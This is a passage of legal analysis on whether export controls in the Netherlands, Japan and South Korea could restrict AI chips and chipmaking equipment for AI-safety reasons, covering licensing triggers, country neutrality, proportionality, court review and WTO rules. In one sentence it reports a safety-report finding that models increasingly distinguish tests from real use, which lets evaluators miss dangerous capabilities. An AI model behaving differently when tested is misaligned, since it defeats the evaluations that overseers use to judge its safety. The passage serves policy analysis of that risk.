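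In Korea, neither element of Article 19(3) is met. A cooling system does not have a high potential for use in WMD, and a developer that is open about its plans shows none of the twelve warning signs. The minister could announce under the residual clause that equipment for unsafe AI developers needs permission. The reference to national security would support this, but the exporter would reply that the opening words of Article 19(3) still require a link to WMD. The controls on Russia are a limited precedent for controlling goods without that link, since the government has defended them as a way to keep goods out of weapons.

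Adding an AI-safety trigger would require a different legal change in each country. For the Netherlands, the EU legislature would have to amend the Dual-Use Regulation, as it did for surveillance technology. Japan's cabinet could amend the export order without the Diet's approval, but only if the danger counted as a matter of international peace and security. In South Korea, the safe course would be for the National Assembly to pass an act.

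### If the developer has a link to weapons or an army

The outcome can change if the developer has some connection with weapons, but the connection has to be fairly specific:

| Added fact | EU | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model could help anyone make a biological weapon | No licence needed | Probably none needed | No licence needed |
| A known customer plans to use the model for a biological weapon | Licence probably needed | Licence needed if METI sends a notice | Probably none needed unless the developer shares the plan |
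| The developer provides office software to an army | No licence needed | Probably none needed | None needed under the general rule |
| The developer also makes weapons | Licence possible for an embargoed destination | Licence needed for specified goods unless the use is clearly civilian | None needed under the general rule for conventional arms |

Article 4 requires the authority to point to somebody's intention, although the words "may be intended" lower the standard of proof. A model's ability to help with a biological weapon is therefore not enough. If it were, Article 4 would cover equipment for almost any data centre that ran an advanced model.

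The case for requiring a licence is stronger if intelligence services learn that a particular group has bought access to the model to design a pathogen. Article 4 does not specify whose intention counts, and it covers items intended even "in part" for use in connection with a weapon. The exporter could argue that the developer ordered the cooling system for the whole data centre, not for one customer's crime. A court would probably still accept the licence requirement, because the danger is grave and the requirement only lets the authority examine the sale.

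METI's guidance on remote uses may make it difficult for Japan to control exports of cooling systems. The guidance treats parts for a general-purpose machine tool as too far removed from the weapons the tool makes, and a cooling system seems at least as far removed from a pathogen that somebody designs with a model. However, the guidance concerns conventional arms, and METI might take a wider view of biological weapons. A notice would be the surest way to require a licence, because METI itself would then judge whether the goods were likely to contribute to a weapon.

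Korea's wording is the least flexible because it refers to the intention of "the importer or the end user of the goods". The end user of a cooling system is the AI developer. If one of the developer's customers planned to make weapons, the wording would not cover the export, even if the plan were known, unless the developer had the same intention or a court treated the customer as an end user of the equipment.

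A developer's work for an army does not by itself bring a cooling system under the EU's control on military end uses. The destination must also be under an arms embargo, which the Regulation defines as one imposed by a Council decision or common position, by the Organisation for Security and Co-operation in Europe or by the UN Security Council. The EU's embargo on China rests on a political declaration by government leaders in 1989, so it is doubtful whether it meets this definition. Even in an embargoed country, providing translation software to the army would not be a military end use of the cooling system. But if the developer used the data centre to design missiles, the authority could argue that the computers were equipment for developing military goods and that the cooling system was a component of that equipment.

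In Japan, a developer that also builds armed drones meets the user test, even if the shipment is for its civilian laboratory. The test applies only to specified goods unless the destination is under a UN embargo, so a cooling system might not need a licence. Integrated circuits are specified goods, so processor chips below the control list's performance threshold would need a licence unless their use was clearly civilian. The developer would still meet the test if it moved its drone business into a subsidiary, because the test also covers buyers that made arms in the past. It would not meet the test merely because another company in its group had always built the drones.

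### Whether AI safety can justify refusing a licence

In these variations, the export needs a licence because of its link to weapons. But once the exporter applies, the authority may want to refuse the licence because the developer is careless. It may want to do the same for listed AI chips, which need a licence whoever the buyer is.

The EU rules on licence decisions are much broader than the triggers, because Article 15 requires authorities to weigh "all relevant considerations", including national security policy. An authority could treat a buyer's record of losing control of its AI systems as one of these considerations. On this view, the trigger determines only who must apply for a licence, and the authority can then consider any serious danger.

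The opposing view is that a licensing power may serve only the purpose of the control. Article 3:3 of the Dutch General Administrative Law Act forbids an authority to use a power for a purpose other than the one for which it was granted. An exporter could therefore argue that AI safety is not "relevant" in the sense of Article 15 if the control exists to keep goods out of weapons.

For listed chips, the broader view is more convincing. The recitals connect Article 15 with human rights as well as security, so an authority can refuse a licence because a police force would abuse the item, even if the item was listed for its use in missiles. The reason for listing an item therefore does not limit the reasons for refusing a licence. The authority would still have to show that it was refusing because the developer posed a genuine security danger, and not simply because it disapproved of how the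 company is run.

For unlisted goods, the purpose argument is stronger. Suppose the Dutch authority requires a licence for the cooling system because it suspects a biological weapons project, and its enquiries then clear the developer and its customers. The system no longer "may be intended" for a weapon, so the reason for requiring a licence has gone. If the authority could still refuse the licence because of the developer's safety record, it could use a weak suspicion about weapons to bring any AI company under control. A Dutch court would probably regard that as a misuse of power.

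While the suspicion lasts, however, a developer's safety practices can be evidence of the weapons risk. A developer that does not screen its customers is more likely to help someone build a biological weapon, whatever its intentions. The authority could refuse the licence for that reason, or make it conditional on screening. This reasoning applies to misuse, but poor safeguards against loss of control are only weak evidence that a customer wants a weapon.

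A Dutch refusal would also require any other EU member state to consult the Dutch authority before licensing an essentially identical sale. That state could still grant the licence, but it would have to explain why.

In Japan, METI (2025) states that, after it has sent a notice, it will grant a licence only once the concern about weapons has gone. This suggests that the decision depends on the weapons concern, although METI does not expressly promise a licence once that concern has gone. A refusal based on AI safety alone would be hard to reconcile with the notice.

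For listed chips, the closest authority is the Tokyo court's 1969 ruling on the exhibition goods. Although those goods already needed approval, the court held that the ministry could not refuse it for a purpose outside the Act. Japan's Supreme Court applied a similar principle in 1978, when it found that a prefecture had abused its power by approving a children's playground to stop a bathhouse from opening nearby.

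These rulings do not confine METI to the military reason for which it listed AI chips. The 1969 court compared the refusal with the purposes of the Act, not with the reason for listing each exhibit. METI could therefore refuse a chip licence because of AI misuse if the misuse threatened international peace and security. An exporter would answer by citing METI's description of its export controls, republished by CISTEC, which says they aim to prevent the spread of WMD and excessive accumulations of conventional arms, and to carry out treaties and other international commitments. But METI has also described the controls as a way to keep sensitive goods from terrorists and others who may engage in activities of concern, which more easily covers misuse by private persons.

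Korean law may give the minister more freedom over licences than over the control list. Article 19(4) of the Foreign Trade Act provides for licensing criteria, set by presidential decree, "for maintaining international peace and security, national security, etc." The provision on listing items mentions the export control regimes, but this paragraph does not. The minister could therefore argue that refusing a licence to export a listed chip to a dangerous developer does not require partner countries' agreement, as long as the refusal protects national security and fits the criteria in the decree.

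An exporter of an unlisted cooling system could object, as one could in the Netherlands, that a suspicion about WMD must not become a pretext for supervising AI companies. Korea's General Act on Public Administration also requires licence conditions to have a substantive connection with the decision and be compatible with its purpose. A condition that a chip buyer screen its customers for biological weapons risks would probably meet that test. It would be harder to defend making the buyer prove that its models will always accept shutdown, unless the minister could show how losing control of them would endanger Korea.

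## Rules that do not name China

The Dutch order and the Japanese ordinance of 2023 name no country as a target. The Dutch rule applies to every destination outside the EU, and the Japanese rule to every destination abroad. Yet both governments acted after the United States restricted sales to China and asked them to do the same. A government could adopt either text for AI safety without changing which exports it covers. The government would then have to explain why it makes exporting to some destinations easier than to others.

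### How the texts cover every destination

Article 2 of the Dutch order in the Staatscourant forbids exporting the listed equipment from the Netherlands without a licence. The order takes its definition of "export" from the EU Regulation, so a machine needs a licence to go to Texas or Shanghai, but not to Dresden. In 2024 the government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that these measures apply to the products companies want to export, not to the companies themselves.

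Japan achieved the same result by adding 23 items to a list that already covered all regions. Article 48(1) of the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act lets the cabinet specify regions as well as goods, as CISTEC explains, so Japan could have chosen a narrower rule. METI's additions of May 2025 do not name a destination either, according to *Japan's 2025 Advanced Semiconductor Export Control Amendment and All-Destination Licensing* (Hamamoto, 2026).

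Sjoerdsma (2026) told the Dutch parliament in May that a country-neutral policy follows from the EU Dual-Use Regulation. This seems to overstate what the Regulation requires. Article 9 does not explicitly require national controls to cover all destinations, and the Commission's compilation of national lists allows for entries that specify particular destinations. Neutrality is better understood as a policy choice that the Dutch government could change.

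### What ministers said about China

On 8 March 2023, Schreinemacher announced the Dutch controls in a letter to the Tweede Kamer that did not mention China. A member of parliament asked why (*Vragen van het lid Eppink (JA21) aan de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel*, Eppink and Schreinemacher, 2023). Schreinemacher replied that Dutch export control policy is "country-neutral", but that officials assessing an application consider the country of destination along with the product, its possible uses and the end user. They decide case by case because two sales to the same country can carry different risks.

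The minister used the term again on 21 April, after a newspaper reported a warning from the Chinese ambassador. In *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking*, Schreinemacher (2023) wrote that the government was discussing its "country-neutral measures" with other countries, including China. She added that trade between the Netherlands and China was worth 73 billion euros in 2021.

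The government had been more open about the background in December 2022, when it told the Tweede Kamer about the American measures on chip exports to China and its own talks with the United States, Japan and others. Van der Putten observed that the Dutch restrictions were widely understood to be aimed mainly at ASML's business with Chinese customers.

Japan's trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, faced the same question on 31 March 2023. He said that the measure covered all regions and that "we do not have any particular country in mind", according to METI's *Press Conference by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)* (2023). He also denied that Japan was following the American controls. A reporter objected that China bought around 30 per cent of Japan's exports of chipmaking equipment. Nishimura answered that about 160 countries, including China, would be ineligible for general licences, and that METI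 would allow exports where it saw no risk of military use.

Jiji Press nonetheless described the rule as made with exports to China in mind in the headline of *半導体規制、7月23日施行 対中輸出を念頭* (2023), and reported that Japan had aligned itself with the United States.

The ordinance did not single out any country, but METI tied it to a military risk from the start. Nishimura said the measure was meant to prevent military use, and METI's official summary of May 2023 repeated that reason. It is more specific than the reference to international peace and security in Baker McKenzie's account of the ordinance.

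### How China's government answered

China's government treated the rules as aimed at China. Two days after Nishimura's press conference, Foreign Minister Qin Gang told Japan's foreign minister that the controls would only strengthen China's drive for self-reliance, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Chinese foreign minister says Japanese chip curbs to drive Beijing's self-reliance* (2023). In April, China urged the World Trade Organization (WTO) to investigate the American, Japanese and Dutch restrictions, according to Caixin's *China Blasts Japan Over Export Curbs on Chipmaking Technology* (2023).

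When METI issued the final ordinance in May, China's commerce ministry called it an abuse of export controls (Xinhua's *China opposes Japan's export control measures for semiconductor manufacturing equipment*, 2023). The Chinese embassy in The Hague said the same of the Dutch order and accused a "certain major country" of coercing its allies (CGTN's *China firmly opposes Netherlands' export measures for semiconductor equipment*, 2023). China also called the Dutch restrictions "discriminatory containment" (CNN's *China urges Japan to end curbs on chip exports*, 2023).

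That last phrase contradicts the claim of neutrality most directly. China objected to whom the rules would affect in practice, so leaving its name out of the text did not address the objection. A new AI safety rationale would not address it either if licensing stayed the same.

### Where the destinations differ

Japan treats destinations differently through its bulk licences. METI sets out who can use these licences in its licensing notices, which are separate from the list of controlled goods. The general licence covers only trusted countries. The special general licence covers more countries but requires the exporter to have an internal compliance programme. The specific licence covers repeated sales to a customer with whom the exporter has a continuing relationship.

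METI's notification of May 2023 and the explanation by Nakagawa and colleagues give the following rules for the 23 new items:

| Destination | Bulk licences for the equipment | Bulk licences for technology to design or make it |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted countries, such as the United States | General or special general | Specific only |
| Certain other places, such as Taiwan and Singapore | Special general | Specific only |
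| Most of the world, including China | Specific only | Specific only |
| A few destinations, such as North Korea | None | None |

An exporter that cannot get a specific licence for a Chinese customer must apply for each shipment separately. Exporters can use one of the two easier licences for 42 countries and regions. These are the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement except Russia and Japan itself, plus Taiwan and Singapore, according to CISTEC's *半導体製造装置23品目の貨物等省令追加に関する省令改正案の概要* (2023). The group therefore includes India and Mexico but not Israel or Brazil.

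This partly supports Nishimura's answer, since China is in the same group as many countries that nobody regards as targets. But METI created that group only in October 2022, the month of the American controls. METI's slides on the change show that exporters lost the special general licence for certain lithography equipment going to countries in that group. In 2023 METI extended the distinction to the new machines.

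METI can also change a country's treatment without changing the list. It did this in 2019, when it restricted exports of chemicals to South Korea (Nakagawa, Kitamura and Zhang, *日本の対中輸出規制*, 2023). Korea began a WTO dispute that September. In March 2023 METI restored the special general licence for the chemicals, and Korea said it would withdraw its complaint. METI then issued a notice moving Korea into the most trusted group from 21 July, two days before the controls on the 23 items took effect.

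Korea, like Japan, groups countries by their record in export control. Its public notice on strategic items places countries that belong to the main export control regimes in a favoured group, called "Ga", and most others in a group called "Na". In September 2019 Korea created a less favourable tier for Japan within "Ga", and it restored Japan's position in April 2023.

The EU's main counterpart is a general authorisation called EU001. It lets exporters send most items on the common list without an individual licence to a few countries, including the United States and Japan but not South Korea. Many machines listed in the Dutch order of 2023 are now on the common list, so EU001 can apply to any that the Regulation does not exclude.

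### Sales to China under the rules

Neither government is known to have published how many licences it granted and refused for the 2023 machines, by destination. Sales are only a rough substitute. China accounted for 33 per cent of ASML's revenue in 2025, according to a question that Sjoerdsma answered, and the company expected about 20 per cent in 2026. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) also puts the 2025 share at nearly a third.

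These figures support the Dutch government's statement that it has not banned exports to China altogether. They do not show how the government treats the machines covered by the order, because ASML also sells other equipment in China.

A licence requirement that names no country can still act as a ban on exports to a particular destination. The Dutch government had licensed the export of one extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine to a Chinese customer, but after an intensive American campaign it decided not to renew the licence in 2019, as van der Putten recounts. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China.

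### Giving the same text a new reason

Both rules already apply to buyers in any country. This suits a danger that does not depend on nationality, since a developer in California or Beijing can lose control of an AI system or let a stranger misuse it.

A rule limited to China would be much harder to justify on these grounds, as would the controls that the MATCH Act demands from allies. Sjoerdsma described those as country-wide controls under which officials would normally refuse applications for China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other countries of concern to the US State Department. If the Netherlands adopted that policy and cited AI safety, an exporter would ask why all the dangerous developers were in countries that Washington distrusts.

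The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise" and objected to its reach beyond American territory, according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). His objection is about who decides on Dutch exports, and it does not commit the Netherlands to treating all destinations alike.

Country-neutral wording makes an AI-safety control easier to draft but does little to establish its legal basis. The government must still show that AI risk counts as public security under EU law, or as international peace and security under Japanese law. A measure that names a country could also be based on AI safety. For example, if an AI system escaped its developer's control in one country, a temporary halt to chip shipments there would be easier to explain than a halt everywhere.

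The wording also does not prove that the original reason was neutral. In a court that followed the Tokyo ruling of 1969, an exporter could cite Nishimura's remarks about military use and the evidence of American requests. A government would do best to say openly that its reason had changed and to explain what new evidence had persuaded it. Simply leaving the Dutch order in place for a different purpose would be awkward, because Minister Schreinemacher told Eppink that the government can withdraw an order once it is no longer needed.

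### Whether allies could keep their exemptions

A government worried about the risks of AI itself has much less reason to make exports to allies easier. Many of the leading AI developers are American, and Japan's trade ministry, METI, chose its most trusted countries for their record on preventing weapons proliferation.

The existing groups are still somewhat useful for AI safety. A country with effective export controls is less likely to let chips or machines pass to an unknown buyer, so officials can reasonably worry less about diversion. This argument does not cover developers in the trusted country who use the chips carelessly themselves. It is even weaker for chipmaking machines, because a plant in Taiwan can supply AI developers all over the world, so its location reveals little about where its chips will go.

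EU law does not forbid treating allies differently from other countries. In *Balkan-Import-Export* (1976), the Court of Justice held that the treaty contains no general principle requiring equal treatment of non-member countries, and that traders cannot rely on one. But an exporter could still use an unexplained exemption for allies as evidence that the government's real concern was China. Japan would face the same problem under the 1969 ruling.

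The exemption could also conflict with WTO rules. The WTO's main agreement on trade in goods, the GATT, generally requires members to treat exports to all other members alike. Its security exception covers only certain circumstances, such as supplies for armed forces and emergencies in international relations. A control based on AI safety alone might not qualify, and the government might have to use the exception for protecting human life instead. That exception does not permit "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail". A government that exempted American developers but not equally careful Chinese ones would struggle to meet this condition.

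Japan could probably defend an exemption based on differences that matter for AI risk. For chips, it might exempt countries that require developers to assess dangerous capabilities, report serious incidents and control access to their systems. For chipmaking machines, it might exempt countries that make their chipmakers check who buys AI chips. METI could create a group of exempt countries through its licensing notices, as it did for lithography equipment in 2022. Applying these tests honestly would be politically difficult because they might exclude an ally or admit a rival.

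Japan's government could instead withdraw the easier licences from everyone. It has already done so for one part of the 2023 controls. An exporter sending technology for designing or making the 23 items can use only the specific bulk licence, even if the customer is in the United States. In April 2025 METI also moved some other goods and technology from the easier licences to the specific one, with a transition period until 28 November. Doing the same for every AI chip and chipmaking machine would fit the safety argument better but would put much more of the burden on trade with allies.

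## Necessity and proportionality: what a government would have to show

Withdrawing the easier licences from allies would make an AI-safety control more consistent, but it would also restrict more trade. In all three countries, the law limits how much a government may restrict trade, even for a lawful purpose. The government would have to show that its control reduces the danger and that no milder measure would work as well. This would be harder in the chip case than in the machine case, because loss of control over AI is less certain than misuse and the three countries have less influence over the supply of AI chips.

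### The limits in each country's law

Article 1 of Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act provides for "the minimum necessary controls" on international transactions, and Article 47 permits exports "under the minimum restrictions" consistent with the Act's purpose (both quoted from Japanese Law Translation's English text). That purpose includes peace and security in Japan and the international community, so a grave danger can justify a strict control.

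Neither article explains how to find the minimum, but Japan's Supreme Court has developed a test for laws that restrict the freedom to do business. In April 1975 it struck down a rule that kept new pharmacies a certain distance from existing ones. The government feared that competition would drive pharmacies to sell defective medicines. The Court found no solid evidence for this fear and thought that inspections and other milder rules could deal with the problem. An exporter could similarly argue that the government has no solid evidence of the risk behind a chip control and that milder rules could deal with it.

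Article 3(2) of South Korea's Foreign Trade Act, in the 2016 text, requires the government to apply trade restrictions only "to the minimum extent necessary" for their purpose. Because this duty covers how officials apply a restriction, an exporter could use it to challenge a single refusal as well as a list entry. The General Act on Public Administration also requires official action to suit its purpose, go no further than necessary and not harm private interests more than the public interest justifies.

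EU law has a similar test, which the European Court of Justice applied to dual-use exports in *Leifer*. It told the German court to examine whether the licensing measures were necessary and appropriate, and whether less restrictive ones could achieve the same aims. It also left national authorities some discretion. If an export threatened public security, they could require the applicant to show that the goods were for civil use. They could also refuse a licence because the goods were objectively suitable for military use, depending on circumstances such as the political situation in the destination country.

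A government that relies on this discretion must still justify its measures. Koutrakos's *Public Security Exceptions and EU Free Movement Law* discusses *Commission v Greece* (2001), a case about emergency oil stocks. Greece let oil companies transfer their storage duty to Greek refineries only if they had bought oil from those refineries in the previous year. The Court held that less restrictive measures could have protected public security. Its Advocate General, who gives the judges an independent opinion, had criticised Greece for not showing why security required the purchase condition.

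### The Dutch argument for proportionality

Schreinemacher argues that the 2023 order on chipmaking machines is proportionate in one sentence of her explanatory note in the Staatscourant. She cites the security implications of uncontrolled exports and the "exceptional position" of the Netherlands in the international semiconductor supply chain. The second point is about effectiveness, because if a Dutch company is the only maker of a machine, the Dutch government can keep it from a buyer altogether by refusing an export licence.

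Schreinemacher also expected the administrative burden to be light. The 24 initial licence applications and 20 a year after that would come from a very small number of companies and concern a small part of their products. The one-off cost to business would be €188,000 to €334,000, and the annual cost would be €20,000 to €54,000, or about €1,000 to €2,700 for each later application. The Dutch advisory board on regulatory burden did not select the order for formal advice, because the effects were so slight.

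These figures cover only paperwork, not sales lost through refusals and delays, although one advanced lithography machine can cost tens of millions of euros. The note also does not consider any milder measure. A court might accept these omissions for a familiar military risk, but a minister relying on a new and disputed reason would need to provide much more justification.

The burden of a chip control would also be harder to estimate. Distributors, server makers and data centre operators all ship AI chips, so the control could affect far more companies than the order on machines did.

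### Whether a chip control would reduce the risk

The Netherlands has little influence over the supply of AI chips. American companies design most of the leading chips, and a Taiwanese company manufactures them. A buyer that could not get H200s through a Dutch dealer could try a dealer in another country. Japan has hardly more influence than the Netherlands. South Korea's influence is in memory, which a TPP threshold does not cover.

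In a case about exports of F-35 fighter jet parts to Israel, the Dutch government's lawyers argued that a Dutch ban would be effectively meaningless because the United States would deliver the parts anyway (WorldECR, 2025). A chip exporter challenging an export ban would cite this argument against the government.

The government could answer by citing *Urgenda* (2019), in which the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order for the state to reduce greenhouse gas emissions. The court rejected the state's defence that the Dutch share of world emissions was very small and that other countries might not do their part. The comparison with chips is imperfect, however, because a cut in Dutch emissions reduces the total unless emissions rise elsewhere as a result, whereas refusing to sell a chip achieves nothing if the buyer gets the same chip from someone else.

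Courts are unlikely to require a control to prevent all access to an item. In *Leifer* the Court of Justice did not ask whether Iraq could have bought the chemicals elsewhere. A government could argue that its control would delay dangerous projects and make them more expensive, and that other suppliers would follow its example. This argument would be much stronger if the main suppliers acted together. A Korean minister needs partner countries in order to list an item, and their participation would also help to show that the control could work.

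EU law also requires a government to pursue its aim consistently. In *Hartlauer* (2009), the Court of Justice rejected an Austrian permit rule for dental clinics because it did not apply to group practices offering the same services. A Dutch chip export control could face a similar objection if a foreign developer could freely rent the same chips in Amsterdam. The government would have to either regulate such rentals under domestic law or explain why they were less dangerous than exports.

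### Whether a milder measure would do

A licence requirement is milder than a ban, provided that officials grant a reasonable number of licences. An exporter could still propose several less restrictive measures:

| Measure | Possible benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to report large orders | The government learns who is building large systems | It cannot stop a shipment |
| Exemption for small orders | Buyers who cannot train the largest models need no licence | Buyers could split or pool orders |
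| Bulk licences for developers that pass a safety audit | Careful developers avoid repeated applications | No accepted audit can show that a developer will keep control |
| Individual licences with safety conditions | Exports continue under supervision | Conditions are hard to enforce abroad |

The government would find it hardest to argue against an exemption for small orders. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. An H200 chip has a capacity of about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If training uses 40 per cent of that capacity, each chip completes about 4 × 10^14 operations per second. A hundred chips would then need about eight years to reach the Act's threshold, while 3,000 would need a little over three months.

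A hospital that orders eight H200s is therefore very unlikely to train a model of that size, but the TPP threshold would still cover its order. In *Campus Oil*, as Koutrakos explains, the Court of Justice examined quantities closely. Ireland could make importers buy from the state refinery only as much as was needed to maintain essential supplies and keep the refinery working. By the same reasoning, a chip control should take account of how many chips a buyer gets. The government could reply that buyers can combine small orders and that developers keep finding ways to train models with less computation. Those are good reasons to set a low exemption limit and require reporting, but not to control an order of eight chips as strictly as an order of 8,000.

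For large orders, the most plausible alternative to refusal is a licence with safety conditions. The authority could require the developer to test its systems for dangerous behaviour, report serious incidents and keep a reliable means of shutting a system down. If the developer broke these conditions, the authority could block further shipments but could not recover the chips already delivered. That risk would justify refusing a developer with a record of broken promises, but not refusing every developer.

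In Japan, Article 67 of the Act requires licence conditions to be the minimum necessary to ensure implementation of the matters covered by the licence. A condition about how a foreign company tests its models is only loosely connected to the export, so METI would have to show why the export would be unsafe without it.

A government might also rely on *Leifer* to make the applicant prove that the buyer is careful. But the applicant in *Leifer* had to prove only that the goods were for civil use, and contracts and technical documents can help to prove that. No developer can yet prove that it will never lose control of a future system. If the authority demanded such proof, the licence requirement would amount to a ban, and the government would have to justify it as a ban.

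An exporter could also object that existing EU legislation makes the control unnecessary. Koutrakos notes that a national restriction is normally unnecessary where EU rules already protect the same interest. The exporter could point to the AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. But those duties depend on a connection with the EU market, so they may not apply to a system that a foreign developer trains and uses only in its own country.

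### How certain the harm must be

The argument for precaution is that a loss of control over a very capable AI system may be irreversible, so a government that waits for proof could act too late. Besides the EU's food-safety cases, the government could cite *Pfizer* (2002), in which the Court of First Instance upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed, although scientists had not proved that this use made human infections harder to treat. The court required a risk assessment as thorough as the circumstances allowed, but not certainty.

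*Pfizer* also supports the opposing argument, because it too excludes purely hypothetical risks. Scientists already knew that bacteria could become resistant to antibiotics, whereas a government worried about loss of control can cite no past disaster. If a frightening forecast were enough, a government could ban exports of almost any new technology. A ban might also cause harm, for example by keeping chips from medical researchers or sending buyers to less careful suppliers.

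The amount of evidence a government needs should probably depend on how much the measure restricts exports. A duty to report large orders needs relatively little. A licence requirement needs a serious assessment of the risk, and a policy of refusing nearly every application needs strong evidence that licence conditions would fail. A measure based on uncertain science would be easier to defend if the government set an end date or committed to reviewing the evidence regularly.

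Among the official assessments of 2026, a government would most likely cite the second International AI Safety Report, published in February. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the work, and an advisory panel included experts nominated by the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The report found that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities needed to escape human control, but were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. It also found that models distinguished tests from real use more often than before, so evaluators could miss dangerous capabilities.

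In the chip case, an exporter would cite the finding that systems did not yet have the necessary capabilities, and the government would cite the other two. AI has advanced considerably since February, so a minister acting in December would also need newer evidence. The assessment provides more support in the machine case. Several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons.

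The paper contains no policy recommendations, and its findings do not show that an export control would help. The government would have to show that itself by explaining why it chose a particular threshold and how far the control would slow dangerous development. With such an analysis, it could probably persuade a court that loss of control was more than a hypothetical risk, if the court accepted precautionary reasoning. The court might then uphold a licence requirement for large orders, but it would be much less likely to accept a near-total ban.

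### Who could challenge a control

In the Netherlands, only someone directly and individually affected by a licence decision can bring an administrative appeal, as the legal scholars Joop Voetelink and Marten Zwanenburg explain in Verfassungsblog's *A Judicial Compromise* (2025). That clearly includes an exporter who is refused a licence and may include the foreign buyer. Campaign groups have generally been unable to use this route, but a 2020 change in the law enabled them to sue in the civil courts. An AI-safety organisation could bring such a case to demand stricter licensing. Claims about arms exports failed in Denmark and Frankfurt because the claimants lacked a sufficiently concrete legal interest, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Courts as Gatekeepers*.

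An exporter appealing against a refusal can also challenge the ministerial order behind it. The law firm VBK reports that the Dutch Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal clarified the test for binding regulations in March 2024. Depending on the case, a court may examine whether a regulation is suitable, necessary and balanced, and may refuse to apply it if it is not. The Dutch judiciary's case-law newsletter, *Jurisprudentienieuwsbrief bestuursrecht* (Rechtspraak, 2024), reports that the dispute concerned a COVID-19 subsidy. Judges might therefore apply the test less strictly to a security measure.

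The F-35 case shows how cautious Dutch judges are about reviewing government decisions on security. The appeal court had found a clear risk that F-35 parts would be used in serious violations of humanitarian law, and ordered a halt to exports. In October 2025 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2025) ruled that the appeal court should not have assessed the risk itself. It gave the minister six weeks to reassess the licence under the correct criterion. Voetelink and Zwanenburg conclude that a court may ask only whether the minister could reasonably have reached the decision.

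An exporter would therefore have little chance of persuading a court to replace the minister's estimate of AI risk with the exporter's own. It would do better to argue that the minister used the wrong criterion or ignored an obvious milder measure, since *Leifer* requires the national court to examine necessity. Judges might also review an AI-safety control more closely than a decision on arms exports. According to Verfassungsblog, the Supreme Court justified its restraint on arms exports partly by the confidential information behind those decisions, but much of the evidence on loss of control over AI is published research.

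In Japan, an exporter can request an administrative review of a refusal, and Article 56 of the Act requires a public hearing where the exporter and other interested persons can present evidence. The exporter can also ask a court to revoke the refusal, but the court may do so only if METI exceeded or abused its discretion. Article 55-13 exempts METI from the usual duties to set review standards and give reasons when it decides on licences under Article 48(1). The exemption does not mention approvals under Article 48(3), so exporters would seem to have more procedural protection if the government based its control on a cabinet decision under Article 10.

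Japanese courts can be stricter about whether an ordinance has a proper statutory basis. In January 2013 the Supreme Court held that the health ministry had exceeded its powers by banning online sales of many non-prescription medicines. The ministry had acted for safety reasons, but the statute did not clearly authorise the ban. An exporter could cite this ruling together with the Tokyo court's 1969 decision, which read export powers strictly.

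In South Korea, a company with a legal interest can ask the administrative courts to cancel a refusal. These courts too check whether the government exceeded or abused its discretion. If a public notice directly restricts the company's basic rights, the company can also complain to the Constitutional Court, which examines whether the restriction has a legitimate purpose, suits that purpose, does no more harm than necessary and strikes a fair balance.

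Koreans who sued for stricter controls would find it harder to win. In 2008 the Constitutional Court rejected complaints that the import rules for American beef gave too little protection against mad cow disease. It would have intervened only if the state had clearly failed to take even minimum protective measures.

### World trade law

Other governments could challenge a control at the WTO. Article XI of the GATT prohibits most export restrictions other than duties and charges. It expressly covers export licences, as the European Court of Justice noted in *Werner*. The government imposing the control would therefore need an exception.

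The security exception in Article XXI allows a state to take action that "it considers necessary" for its essential security interests, but only in situations such as military supply or an emergency in international relations. In *Russia — Traffic in Transit* (2019), a WTO panel held that the panel itself, rather than the state invoking the exception, could decide whether such an emergency existed. The chip case involves no military customer, and poor safety practices at a civilian AI developer are not obviously an emergency between states.

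The exception for human life and health, in Article XX(b), fits the chip case better. WTO panels consider how much a measure contributes to its aim, how severely it restricts trade and whether a reasonable alternative exists. In *EC — Asbestos* (2001), the WTO's Appellate Body held that a government may rely in good faith on a respected minority scientific opinion. This would help a government facing disagreement among AI experts, although the evidence that asbestos kills was far stronger than the evidence on loss of control over AI. If a state lost such a case and kept its export control, the complaining country could seek permission to retaliate against its trade.
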